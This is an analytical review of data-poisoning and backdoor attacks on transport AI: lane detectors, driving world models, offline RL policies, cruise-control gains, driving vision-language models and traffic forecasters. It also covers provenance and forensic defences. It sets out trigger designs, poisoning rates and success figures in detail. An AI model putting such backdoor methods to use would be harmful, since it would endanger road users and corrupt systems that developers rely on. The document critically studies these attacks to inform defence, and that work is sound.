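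NIST also reports that attackers usually need to control a large percentage of the participants to ruin the shared model, while compromised participants can plant backdoors with less visible damage. Most of these backdoors fade if the compromised participants stop taking part regularly. These findings concern federated learning in general. If a server picks a few thousand cars at random each round from a fleet of millions, it would rarely pick a single hijacked car, so that car's backdoor would probably fade.

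A flaw that let an intruder into many cars at once would change that. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes cars whose functions depend on frequent wireless updates and on software from many suppliers, who stay in continuous contact with the manufacturer to deliver it. An intruder could get in through any of those connections.

### How much of the data outsiders can reach

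Most training data appears to be out of outsiders' reach. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6% of practitioners said that third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that it was publicly accessible. The publicly accessible share fell to 4.7% when the paper counted only systems whose inputs after deployment were also open to outsiders. An attacker needs access to those inputs to show the model a trigger, and for road vehicles that access is easy to get because anyone can put something in front of a car's camera.

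The 71.6% figure is less reassuring than it seems because it covers only access by outsiders, not by a company's own staff. It also describes the finished dataset, which the developer may have filled with material from the internet before restricting access. Among practitioners who called their data inaccessible, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from them. Only 9.2% of the sample, about 25 people, worked for carmakers or their suppliers.

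Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with 32 published backdoor papers. In 20 of the papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. That was the least common share for practitioners to take from public sources, since they tended to take either a large part of their data from them or none. They conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. This is a fair objection to the driving-policy experiments, which poisoned at least 10% of the data, but it is weaker against the lane-detection attack, which poisoned 1%.

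### Has anyone done this to a transport system?

Neither NIST's taxonomy nor the 2022 practitioner survey reports a confirmed case of poisoning in an operating transport system. The closest incidents in the survey were two respondents' accounts of image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that led to dangerous path planning. Grosse and colleagues class these as evasion, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

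Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the attack they devised. They searched two collections of web images for sites where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found one match in the first collection, a site owned by a domain speculator who was showing advertisements, and none in the second. Both collections held general web images, so the search has no direct bearing on driving data.

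These sources do not establish whether anyone has poisoned the training data of a transport system. Answering that thoroughly would require searching the incident databases. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) lists nine of them in its current version. The largest, run by the OECD, held more than 16,600 entries in July 2026. Even a full search could miss a case, because most of the databases depend on press articles and there is no established procedure for reporting an AI security incident. Reporting schemes for autonomous-vehicle accidents exist, but they deal with malfunctions, so a crash caused by a backdoor would probably be recorded as a recognition error.

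Bieringer and colleagues count something as an AI security incident only if it causes harm, such as injury, property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. This definition also leaves out a backdoor whose trigger has never appeared, since it has harmed no one. Under the definition, such a backdoor is at most a vulnerability, even if the developer knows about it.

Companies that do find a problem often publish little about it. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) gathered 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and new enquiries, and they complain that published accounts leave out crucial facts about the company and the application. Accidental errors can also look like poisoning. One practitioner in the 2022 survey described how a badly configured filter had let one very common family of malware skew a detector's training data.

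Still, malicious poisoning of transport models has probably been rare so far. The lack of known cases is some evidence of this, since the attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on VirusTotal came to light without any special reporting scheme. People who want to disrupt transport also have simpler methods. But nobody has looked hard enough to usefully estimate how often poisoning has happened.

### What a record of origin consists of

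If a developer can't keep every possible saboteur away from the data, the next best thing is a verifiable record of where each example came from and who has changed it since, known as data provenance. In 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a guidance sheet, *AI Data Security*, with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and international partners. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to owners and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The sheet concentrates on the data supply chain, poisoned data and drift (gradual change in the data over time), according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*. Its advice includes tracking provenance and using digital signatures to verify trusted revisions, as CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025)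 reports.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits. Changing a single pixel of a photograph gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Anyone who has the original hash can therefore check whether a file has changed.

A hash doesn't show who made the file, and an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash next to it. A digital signature addresses both problems. The camera holds a secret key and uses it to compute a signature from the hash of each photograph, together with the time, the place and the camera's serial number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the secret key can produce one. The earlier the camera signs, the fewer people have had a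 chance to interfere. But the key has to be stored in a car that stands unattended in the street, and criminals already get at the electronics of parked cars. Sghaier and colleagues mention a Toyota RAV4 that thieves stole in 2022 by attacking its internal network using a JBL speaker.

Hardly any photograph goes into training exactly as the camera took it. Software crops it, blurs faces and changes its size, and each of these steps changes the hash. The developer therefore needs a log in which every step adds a record $r_k$ of what went in, what came out, which program did the work and who ran it. Each new entry also covers the one before:

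$$e_k=H(e_{k-1}\,\|\,r_k)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and the bars mean the two pieces are joined end to end. Rewriting the third record changes $e_3$ and every later entry. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute all these entries, so the developer should regularly deposit the latest one with someone outside the company.

Without such a log, hashes raise too many false alarms to be very useful. Carlini and colleagues found that about 175 million of LAION-400M's 408 million pictures had changed within five months of its release, mostly because websites constantly alter their images. They looked at a few thousand of those sites and saw nothing malicious. A strict hash check would have thrown out every changed picture, more than 40% of the collection. Hashes are also useless if no one checks them. Two older collections of face photographs came with hashes, but nearly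 all the programs that people used to download the photographs ignored them.

Once the pictures and labels are ready, the developer lists the hash of every file, then hashes the whole list. This final hash identifies the dataset version, so engineers can say exactly which 50,000 photographs a model learnt from. A fixed version also preserves any poison it contains. Carlini and colleagues point out that a malicious edit captured in a published Wikipedia snapshot stays there for good, even if a moderator undoes it on the live site minutes later.

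Finally, the developer signs the hash of the model's weights along with the dataset version, the training code and the name of any downloaded model it started from. The car checks the signature before loading the weights. This stops someone from swapping the model on its way to the car, but it doesn't prove that the model came from the stated data, because a dishonest training company could use other photographs and sign a false statement. The customer could repeat the training and compare the weights, but training involves random choices, and unless both runs use the same ones, the weights will differ even if the data is the same.

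### A doctored photograph and a staged street

Suppose a labeller takes a signed photograph of a stop sign, pastes a yellow square onto it and labels it "speed limit". The training software recomputes the file's hash and rejects the file because the hash no longer matches the camera's signature. The labeller might instead log the new file as an ordinary crop of the original. An auditor can then repeat the crop on the original and see that the result has no yellow square. Provenance works well here because the attacker has to change something the camera has already signed.

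A signed log is less effective at exposing tampering if the labeller leaves the photograph alone and changes only the label. The contractor pays the labeller to choose labels, so the false label enters the log as properly signed work and passes every check. The log does record who made the label, so once a second labeller or a failed test casts suspicion on it, the developer can pull up everything else from the same account. The log may also help establish intent. If a week of cyclist labels is missing, a record of a program crashing at that moment suggests an accident, while a record of an employee deleting them by hand does not.

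Someone could also poison the data without touching a file, by putting the yellow square on a real speed-limit sign that a recording car will pass. The camera would sign the picture, and the labeller would correctly write "speed limit". Every signature would be valid and every log entry true. The developer would have no reason to doubt the picture, because the sticker really was there. The record would prove that this camera produced this picture at this place and time, but it couldn't show that someone put the sticker there in order to be photographed. The camera would also sign a picture of a screen held in front of its lens.

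The record can still make a staged scene easier to investigate. If 200 photographs show a yellow square and all of them come from one junction in one week, the pattern is suspicious. A developer could also limit how many examples any single place may contribute, so that an attacker would have to work in many places, which takes more time and increases the risk of being seen. But to notice the pattern, someone has to think of counting yellow squares, and a developer who knew to count them would already have found the trigger.

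### Tracing a failure back to its examples

Investigators have a better chance of finding poisoned data after a failure, because they then have an input that the model got wrong. For example, a car might misread a stop sign with a sticker on it and store the picture. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces this kind of misclassification back to the malicious training examples behind it.

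The obvious way to find out whether training example $j$ is to blame is to train the model again without it and see how the loss on the failed picture $x$ changes:

$$I_j=\ell\big(f_{\theta_{-j}}(x),y\big)-\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x),y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\theta_{-j}$ are the weights after training without example $j$. If $I_j$ is strongly negative, removing the example repairs the error. Testing 50,000 photographs this way would require training 50,000 models, which is impractical. Koh and Liang, whose work NIST summarises, instead used influence functions to estimate which examples most influence a given prediction without retraining for each one.

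This method can miss a backdoor. If 200 photographs all teach the same rule, removing one leaves 199 that still teach it, so each $I_j$ may be close to zero even though the 200 together caused the failure. Investigators do better to remove examples in groups, which they can draw from a provenance record, such as everything from one labelling account, junction or public dataset. If one of 40 contributors is guilty, they can find the source in about six training runs by leaving out half the remaining suspects' data each time. This works only if the model still performs well enough on the reduced data for the result to be informative. The search could also fail if several contributors are guilty, because the error might persist whichever half the investigators remove.

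Such a search also needs the exact version of the training set that the model learnt from, and the picture that set off the failure. A car that keeps only its latest few seconds of video may have overwritten the picture before anyone asks for it. In federated learning, the server never had the recordings. If it kept each car's updates, investigators might trace the fault to particular cars, but the recordings those cars trained on may no longer exist.

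## Poisoning experiments on road vehicles

A misread stop sign is dangerous only if the rest of the car acts on it. Researchers have planted backdoors at every stage of the driving pipeline, from perception and prediction to the planner and the controller, which turns the planned path into steering, throttle and braking. They have also planted backdoors in vision-language models that handle several stages at once.

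### Lanes that shift when a cone appears

A lane detector finds points along each lane line in a photograph of the road, and the car uses these points to steer. Han and colleagues published the first backdoor attack on lane detectors in 2022. Zhang and colleagues followed in 2024 with BadLANE, whose trigger resembles splashes of mud. According to *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Han's team worked only with unchanging scenes, and BadLANE's mud is easy to spot. This third study used an image generator to add traffic cones or mud that looked natural in the scene.

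The attacker in the study can edit the training set and knows which detector the developer will use. Each poisoned photograph has one of three false labels: one removes all the lane lines, one moves them all sideways by the same distance, and one bends a line away from its true course. Moving the lines is probably more dangerous than removing them, because the car still has lines to follow, whereas a car that detects none might hand control back to the driver.

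With 10% of the training images poisoned, the shift had success rates of 68% to 77% against four detectors on CULane, a set of mostly urban photographs. On TuSimple, which shows motorways, the rates were 72% to 94%. The success rate is the share of points on lane lines that the detector puts within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them. One of the detectors, LaneATT, places only 75% of points correctly when trained on clean data, so its attack success rate of 74% is probably close to the maximum.

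The team also ran the two older attacks for comparison. On LaneATT and CULane, averaged over the three false labels, the new attack had a success rate of 77%, against 64% for Han's and 55% for BadLANE. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the older triggers covered 900 pixels and the new one could fill a square of 1,600. Size makes a large difference, since shrinking the square to 100 pixels cut the success rate of the shift from 74% to 32%.

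The study's lowest poisoning rate is also uncertain. The team equates 1% with 177 images, but 1% of the 88,880 images it reports for CULane's training set is 889. Either the detectors trained on about a fifth of that set, or the 177 images were only 0.2% of it. The second possibility would make the attack easier for someone with limited access.

In a physical test, the researchers placed two types of real cone on four closed roads and took 100 photographs by day and by night. The attack's success rate on LaneATT was 57%, falling to between 45% and 49% when they added artificial rain, blur or obstructions. The drop from 74% is modest, given that the poisoned training images contained only computer-generated cones. But the researchers didn't use the detector's output to drive a car, and the paper doesn't report how an unpoisoned detector performed on the same photographs.

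A dishonest labeller could attempt something similar by moving the lane lines in the labels of photographs that already contain a cone. Cones are a risky trigger for the attacker, though, because the backdoor responded to cones of different shapes and colours and might well be set off by the first roadworks encountered during road tests.

### Lidar and combined sensors

Lidar measures distance, so an attacker needs a trigger with a distinctive shape or position, and a flat coloured sticker works poorly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues published a backdoor attack on lidar object detection in 2022.

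Some vehicles use sensor fusion, which feeds camera and lidar data into one model. Fusion could make certain kinds of poisoning easier to catch. If someone pastes a cone into a photograph, the lidar scan from the same moment still shows an empty road, and a data check could look for such mismatches. The check would not flag a real cone, because it would appear in both the photograph and the scan.

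Fusion also doesn't force a model to use both sensors. If the camera image alone is enough to predict the false label, training may produce a model that relies only on the camera for that label. The lane study used only photographs, and *BadDreamer*, an attack on a prediction model, used only a front camera, so neither shows how much fusion would help.

### A rider who vanishes from the forecast

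A video world model predicts the next camera frames from the last few. A planner can read this forecast from the model's representation, the internal numbers used to draw the predicted frames, without waiting for the frames themselves. *BadDreamer* attacks a pair of open-source research models that work this way. VaViM makes the forecast and VaVAM plans the path.

The attacker can add poisoned clips to the data on which a developer fine-tunes the world model, but can't alter the planner's training data or the software in the car. Each poisoned clip has eight frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The researchers edited an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged. The world model learns to predict that the road ahead will be empty soon after this rider appears.

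This attack needs no false labels, because the training target is the rest of the video. The attacker can't stage it in the street, since a real rider doesn't vanish between two frames, and so has to edit the video files. A digital signature from the camera would expose the edit.

The table shows results for cases where the rider was visible in all four frames that the world model received. A path counts as "driving on" if the planner continued forward where it should have yielded.

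| World model | Rider missing from forecast | Planner drives on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% of clips poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% of clips poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

When the test included clips that showed the rider in only some of the four frames, the 5% model's joint rate fell to 64.8%.

It may seem odd that the planner drove on, since its own training data were clean. The planner is a function $G$ that turns the representation $H$ and a route command $c$ into a path:

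$$\hat{A}=G(H,c)$$

From clean recordings it learnt to avoid a rider when $H$ indicates one and to carry on when $H$ indicates a clear road. Both rules are correct. When the yellow rider appears, however, the poisoned world model produces a representation $H^{*}$ close to the one for an empty road, $H_{\text{clear}}$, and so

$$G(H^{*},c)\approx G(H_{\text{clear}},c)$$

The planner responds sensibly to a false forecast of the road. Its own training data are clean, so an audit of them would find nothing wrong. The researchers trained the planner on top of the poisoned world model and kept that model's weights fixed, so the clean data couldn't correct the forecast. If those data had included many yellow riders, the planner might have learnt to react to whatever trace of them remained in $H$.

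The table supports the claim that the poison reached the planner, because unsafe paths rose from 17.5% to 90.3% even though the planner's recordings were always clean. The evidence is weaker that the planner drives on because the rider has vanished from the predicted frames. The published rates imply that, with the clean model, the planner drove on in about 67% of the cases where the rider vanished and 6% of those where he didn't. With the 2.5% model, the figures are 81% and 100%. A rider counts as vanished only if he is missing from all four predicted frames, so the representation may already have been misleading while he was still partly visible. The predicted video is therefore an unreliable guide to what the planner receives.

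The test was also open-loop, meaning the researchers scored planned paths against recorded video, and no real or simulated car followed them. The threshold for "driving on" was a forward movement of 1.0, presumably in metres, so a car that slowed to a crawl could still count as unsafe. There were also few test clips. The paper lists 28 validation clips for the 5% attack, although most of its percentages fit 80 clips better.

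On clean clips, the poisoned models scored somewhat better than the clean one for both video quality and path accuracy, so those scores would not have revealed the attack. Testing on a range of ordinary cyclists might have, because a developer could notice that the model lost too many of them. The full attack, from forecast to unsafe path, succeeded in 24.6% of cases with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle.

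### Two passing cars as a trigger

Some research systems replace the separate stages with one learned policy that turns what the car senses directly into steering and throttle commands. Offline reinforcement learning trains such a policy on recorded driving. Each moment in the recording has a score, called a reward, and the policy learns to choose actions that lead to a high total over the trip. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, the trigger is the movement of other cars. In the simplest version, the victim suddenly turns left when two cars pass it at the same time.

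The paper assumes the attacker is an annotation contractor who can read and change the whole dataset but doesn't know which training algorithm the developer will use. It notes that nuScenes credits an outside company, Scale AI, with its labels. However, the attack also changes the car's recorded actions and the rewards, which a contractor hired to draw boxes around vehicles probably wouldn't supply.

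The attack also needs a lot of data. The researchers poisoned 10% of the recordings and added an equal number in which other cars did something similar to the trigger but the victim drove normally. Without these extra recordings, maneuvers that only resembled the trigger, such as a single car passing, usually set off the backdoor. In total, the attacker supplied roughly a fifth of the data.

The tests took place in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on maps of three difficulty levels. A run counted as a failure if the car didn't reach its destination safely, whether or not it hit another vehicle. When the trigger was two cars passing together, a poisoned agent trained with the CoptiDICE algorithm failed in all 100 runs on every map. Without the trigger, it failed in 0%, 15% and 33% of runs on the easy, medium and hard maps, compared with 0%, 23% and 18% for a clean agent. A more complicated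 trigger, in which one car brakes ahead while another overtakes, caused failures in 90%, 73% and 56% of runs.

The researchers attacked five kinds of agent, and their main results cover three. An agent that only imitates recorded driving failed in 35% of runs on the hard map without the trigger and 31% with it, so the attack did not work on that agent. Another agent never failed on the hard map when trained on clean data, but after poisoning it failed in 37% of runs even without the trigger, which routine validation should have caught.

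These tests are more realistic than *BadDreamer*'s in that the simulated car carries out its decisions, which affect what happens next, but less realistic in that MetaDrive gives the agent a summary of its surroundings instead of raw sensor data. The tests therefore involve no detector that could miss the passing cars.

The researchers tried two defences. Smoothing the recorded trajectories before training cut failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the planted action was sudden braking, but made no difference when it was a left turn. Differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise, left failures at 100%.

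### A backdoor in a conventional cruise control

A backdoor doesn't need a neural network with millions of weights. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, planted one in the kind of controller that engineers have used for decades. A PID controller for adaptive cruise control has three adjustable numbers, the gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$:

$$u_k=K_p e_k+K_i\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i T_s+K_d\,\frac{e_k-e_{k-1}}{T_s}$$

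Here $u_k$ is the acceleration command, $e_k$ is the difference between the actual and desired distance to the car in front, and $T_s$ is the time between measurements. The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The team also attacked a related design called LQR, which multiplies several measurements, such as distance and relative speed, by gains chosen to minimise a cost function. Engineers often calculate the gains for both designs from recordings of how the car responds to commands, so false values in the recordings lead to bad gains.

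The planted weakness is a resonance. A child on a swing goes higher if someone pushes at the right rhythm, and a car with a poisoned controller overreacts if the distance ahead grows and shrinks at one particular frequency. The attack makes this number as large as it can without making the car unstable:

$$\|G\|_\infty=\sup_{\omega}\,\sigma_{\max}\big(G(e^{j\omega})\big)$$

Here $G$ describes how the controlled car responds to a disturbance of frequency $\omega$, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which the car amplifies that disturbance, and the formula takes the largest value over all frequencies. In a lane-keeping test, altering 10% of the data points raised this peak from 0 to 7.96 decibels, which is about two and a half times the original amplitude. The attacker needs a model of the car, knowledge of the tuning method, and write access to the recordings, perhaps through the data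 loggers in test cars or an outside data supplier.

To trigger the cruise-control backdoor, the attacker speeds up and slows down rhythmically in front of another car, whose ordinary cruise control copies the rhythm. The victim, following that second car, overreacts and runs into it, while the attacker drives away undamaged. Burbano and colleagues ran 140 simulations in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. When the attacker's acceleration stayed at or below 3 m/s², a third of the attacks on PID and 78% of those on LQR caused a crash. Between 3.5 and 5 m/s², every attack did. Cars with clean controllers never crashed. An acceleration of 5 m/s² takes a car from rest to 100 km/h in under six seconds, so other drivers would notice someone who kept speeding up and braking this hard.

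For lane keeping, the trigger is a row of patches on the road that makes the measured lane position sway from side to side. The researchers chose a sway just strong enough to bring a car with a clean controller to the lane line. Under the same sway, a car with a poisoned PID controller crossed the line by 62% of the car's width (about 1.3 metres), and one with a poisoned LQR controller crossed it by 43% (about 0.9 metres).

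The team also checked whether an automated search for dangerous manoeuvres would reveal the cruise-control backdoor. In 30 runs per controller, the search tool, Acero, found one crash with PID and none with LQR. At each step, Acero chooses the action that comes closest to causing a collision, but this attack requires the gap to widen first.

Finally, the researchers installed poisoned controllers on small laboratory robots travelling at 1 m/s. When the robot in front varied its speed by 0.25 m/s, the one behind hit it in half the trials. When the variation was 0.5 m/s or more, they collided in every trial. Robots with clean controllers never collided. The team ran only a few trials of each kind.

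Burbano and colleagues propose two defences, both changing how engineers calculate the gains. One, regularisation, penalises large values. It lowered the peak from 3.3 to 0.93 decibels for PID cruise control and from 7.96 to 3.67 decibels for PID lane keeping. For LQR cruise control, the peak stayed at 14.31 decibels, about a fivefold amplification, because the penalty in that method applies to intermediate quantities and not to the gains. These are the lowest peaks from a range of penalty strengths, and the comparison doesn't show how well the cars then drove. A heavy enough penalty pushes PID gains towards zero, so the controller barely reacts.

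The other defence, robust optimisation, works for LQR. The engineer assumes that nobody has changed any value in the recordings by more than $\varepsilon$, and chooses gains $K$ that perform well while keeping the peak low for every dataset within that distance:

$$\min_K L(K)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|G_K\|_\infty\le\gamma\ \ \text{for all }\Delta\text{ with }\|\Delta\|_{\max}\le\varepsilon$$

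$L$ measures driving performance on the recorded data, $\Delta$ is the possible tampering and $\gamma$ is the highest peak the engineer will accept. This amounts to infinitely many conditions, but the researchers prove that they are all covered by a single condition that a computer can check. The result resembles a certified defence, except that it limits the size of each change instead of the number of poisoned examples. The guarantee does not cover changes larger than $\varepsilon$. In simulation, the defended controller's response after poisoning stayed very close to that of a clean one.

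Controllers like these are also much easier to inspect than a neural network. An engineer with a model of the car can plot its amplification at every frequency, as the researchers do, and a planted resonance shows up as a peak. No comparable plot exists for a lane detector, because nobody can list every object that might appear on a road.

### Long answers and questions in Chinese

A backdoor in a vision-language model changes the text the model produces about a scene. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make answers longer, reasoning that a car waiting for a long answer might brake too late. They used DriveLM's public set of questions and answers about driving scenes. In 10% of the training examples, they blended a faint reflection of an object, such as a bicycle or a bus, into the front-camera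 picture and put a long irrelevant passage before the correct answer.

At that poisoning rate, the attack was unreliable. Depending on the reflected object and the added passage, it succeeded on between 0% and 46% of triggered inputs with Qwen2-VL, a model with 2 billion parameters, and on 13% to 43% with the larger LLaMA-Adapter. With a bicycle reflection, success on LLaMA-Adapter rose from 3% at 5% poisoning to 71% at 20%. (At three of the four poisoning rates, the paper prints identical figures for both kinds of passage, so some may be copying errors.)

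Liu and colleagues measured the delay by the number of words in the model's answers. In one case, LLaMA-Adapter's answers grew from an average of 177 words to 229. If the model produced 20 words a second, the extra 52 would take 2.6 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 36 metres in that time. But a normal answer would take almost nine seconds at the same word rate, so the model would be too slow to decide when to brake even without the attack. The attack would be a greater concern in a system that normally gives very short answers.

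Reflections are common on real roads. A backdoor trained on one object also responded to similar ones, such as a motorbike instead of a bicycle, and to some extent to reflections captured by other cameras. It might therefore activate in front of a shop window during testing, long before the attacker wanted to use it.

In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used graffiti on a building and a question in Chinese instead of English as a combined trigger. They added the graffiti digitally to DriveLM pictures and trained two sizes of a research model called DriveVLM to give the attacker's chosen response when both signals were present. On the larger model, the attack succeeded on 75%, 95% and 100% of triggered inputs at poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%. The abstract gives a 90% success rate for 10% poisoning, but 90% is the average of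 those three results.

Each individual success rate in the paper is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a test with only 20 triggered inputs. If so, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%.

The graffiti contributed little. In separate tests, graffiti alone succeeded on an average of 30% of triggered inputs with the smaller model and 12% with the larger one, while the Chinese question alone succeeded on 85% and 95%. An attacker using graffiti could therefore do little without also getting the car's software or a passenger to ask the question in Chinese.

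Some measures of performance on clean inputs improved after the poisoning. For the larger model at 10% poisoning, BLEU-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, rose from 57.1 to 64.7. Two other measures of similarity to the reference, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, fell slightly, but a developer who relied on BLEU-1 would have preferred the poisoned model. Wang and colleagues think the triggers acted as a kind of extra training that made the model more robust. This is doubtful, because the three older attacks they ran for comparison also raised BLEU-1 at that poisoning rate.

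### Which triggers were physically real

The table gives the most realistic test of each attack.

| Study | Trigger | Most realistic test | Result of that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* | Traffic cone | 100 photographs of real cones on closed roads | Lane points shifted at a rate of 57% |
| *BadDreamer* | Delivery rider in yellow | Rider edited into recorded video | Unsafe planned paths |
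| *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* | Movements of other cars | Simulator in which the car acts on its decisions | Failed simulated trips |
| Burbano and colleagues | Rhythmic speed changes ahead | Laboratory robots at 1 m/s | Physical collisions |
| Liu and colleagues | Faint reflection | Reflection edited into photographs | Longer text |
| Wang and colleagues | Graffiti and a question in Chinese | Graffiti edited into photographs | Attacker's chosen text |

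Only the cones and the robots' speed changes were physical, and in both studies the researchers still created the poisoned training data on a computer. Attacks probably look more effective in edited images, because the editor controls the trigger's size, position and brightness. In the lane study, the attack's success rate fell from 74% in edited pictures to 57% with real cones, which gives a rough idea of the difference, although the roads changed as well as the cones.

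None of the six studies combined a real trigger, a learned perception model and a moving vehicle that acted on the model's output. The robot experiments came closest, but their backdoor was in a simple controller that received lidar distances. The reflection and graffiti experiments were furthest from reproducing a road accident, because their models only produced text, which no planner or brake acted on.

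None of the six studies tested a production vehicle. Some of the researchers who attacked lane detectors work at a laboratory of the carmaker Changan, but the detectors were public research models. Burbano and colleagues have begun reporting their findings to companies such as Waymo, Zoox and Nuro, but the findings don't show that those companies' vehicles are vulnerable.

Limited access may explain much of this gap. Anyone who buys a car can try an evasion attack on it, but planting a backdoor by data poisoning requires retraining the model, and outside researchers don't have a manufacturer's training data or software. The lack of successful poisoning attacks on production cars is therefore weak evidence that those cars would resist one. To settle the question, a manufacturer would have to poison a copy of its own model and test it in a car on a track.

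## Poisoning experiments on traffic control, aviation, shipping and rail

A backdoor in one car endangers the people near it, but one in a traffic management system can affect hundreds of drivers at once, more often by delaying them than by injuring them. Researchers have planted backdoors in models that prevent or forecast congestion. Most experiments on traffic signals and aircraft tracking have sent false data to models that were already trained, rather than poisoning their training data.

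### One car that keeps a ring road moving

Dense traffic can jam without an accident or a bottleneck. Sugiyama and colleagues showed this by asking drivers to follow one another round a circular track at a constant speed. Small deviations grew into stop-and-go waves. Stern and colleagues later removed such waves by automating a single car, and Wu and colleagues trained a neural network to do the same in simulation.

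In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in a controller of this kind. They simulated 21 vehicles on a single-lane ring 230 metres long, using SUMO, which models each vehicle separately. The learned controller drives one car and responds to that car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. The attacker takes a working controller, retrains it on 80,000 genuine examples and 800 poisoned ones (just under 1%), and passes it to the user. An outsider who could only contribute data would have less control.

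The trigger is a combination of speeds and distance that a human driver can create by slowing down in front of the automated car. In the congestion attack, the automated car responded by braking hard and then speeding up again, whereas the clean controller would have accelerated gently. About 25 seconds later, stop-and-go waves had returned and some cars came to a standstill. Because the waves travel away from the attacker, drivers caught in them would struggle to work out who caused them.

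A second backdoor makes the automated car crash into the car in front. Wang and colleagues call it an insurance attack, since in many countries the driver behind is always at fault. When the car in front is about two metres away and moving at half the automated car's speed, the backdoored controller accelerates instead of braking. The automated car crashed in all 20 simulations, each with a different starting arrangement. In the run the paper describes in detail, the speeds imply an impact at about 9 km/h, which would probably damage the bumpers more than it would hurt anyone. But the two stopped cars brought the whole ring to a halt. On a two-lane ring, a similar crash blocked one lane and set off traffic waves in the other.

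Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, against 469.2 for the clean one. A buyer who tested it only in normal traffic would have no reason to reject it. But the attacker runs a risk that real drivers will set off the backdoor by accident, because they are more varied than the simulated ones and a car braking two metres ahead is ordinary in a queue.

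Wang and colleagues also argue that the number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on how much clean data the controller requires. Their proof concerns how many examples describe the trigger conditions accurately. If a quantity such as the gap between cars varies over a range $R$ and the permitted error is $\epsilon$, it is enough to have

$$N\ \ge\ \left(\frac{4\sqrt{\pi}\,R}{\epsilon}\right)^5$$

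provided $N$ also exceeds a second, usually smaller, term. The amount of clean data is indeed absent. However, the formula asks for about 18,000 examples even when the permitted error is as large as the whole range, so it guarantees nothing about the 800 in the experiment. It also doesn't prove that a network will learn the backdoor from those examples. The experiment shows that 800 were enough on this ring, but not whether they would be enough with ten times as much clean data.

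### Forecasts that follow the attacker's curve

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) poisoned three public datasets of real road-sensor readings. Forecasting models trained on them take 12 time steps of readings and predict the next 12. The attacker chooses some sensors and moments in the record, slightly alters the four readings before each moment, and replaces the next seven with a chosen curve. The model learns to forecast that curve whenever the four altered readings appear. As in *BadDreamer*, the attacker needs no separate false labels, because the later part of the recording serves as the label.

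The table gives average errors for three forecasting models. In the columns headed "attacker's curve", a low error means that the forecast closely matches what the attacker wanted.

| Dataset | Clean models, real traffic | Clean models, attacker's curve | Poisoned models, real traffic | Poisoned models, attacker's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.3 | 35.6 | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| PEMS04 | 24.3 | 46.8 | 22.6 | 26.2 |
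| PEMS08 | 19.3 | 40.7 | 19.7 | 21.5 |

The poisoned models followed the attacker's curve about as closely as they followed real traffic, and their ordinary forecasts lost little accuracy. The attack also worked on models other than the one the researchers used to design it. Some models were much easier to poison than others. On PEMS03, randomly generated triggers worked almost as well as the carefully designed ones against the FEDformer model, but had no visible effect on the TimesNet model.

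The attack by Lin and colleagues could alter up to about a tenth of all readings, although their description of the poison, 3% of the time steps at 30% of the sensors, suggests about 1%. Each chosen time step brings 11 altered readings with it. If the altered stretches never overlapped, they would cover a third of the record at those sensors, but overlaps would lower that figure. The attack still worked with half as many poisoned time steps.

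The attacker must also be able to alter live readings later to present the trigger. Someone with that access could falsify the readings and skip the poisoning. A backdoor helps mainly by turning a small, brief change in the input into a large error in the forecast. Lin and colleagues warn that this could cause widespread congestion, and they mention Google's Project Green Light as an example of forecasting used to time traffic lights. They tested only the forecasts and did not simulate how signals or vehicles would respond.

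Other research on traffic forecasters focuses on evasion. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) attacked five forecasters and found that training a model to resist one kind of altered input could make it more vulnerable to another kind than an undefended model.

### False queues at traffic lights

In *Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how a poisoned signal controller might mistake a congested road for an empty one and shorten its green light. Their example is hypothetical, and they say backdoor threats have so far appeared only in academic research.

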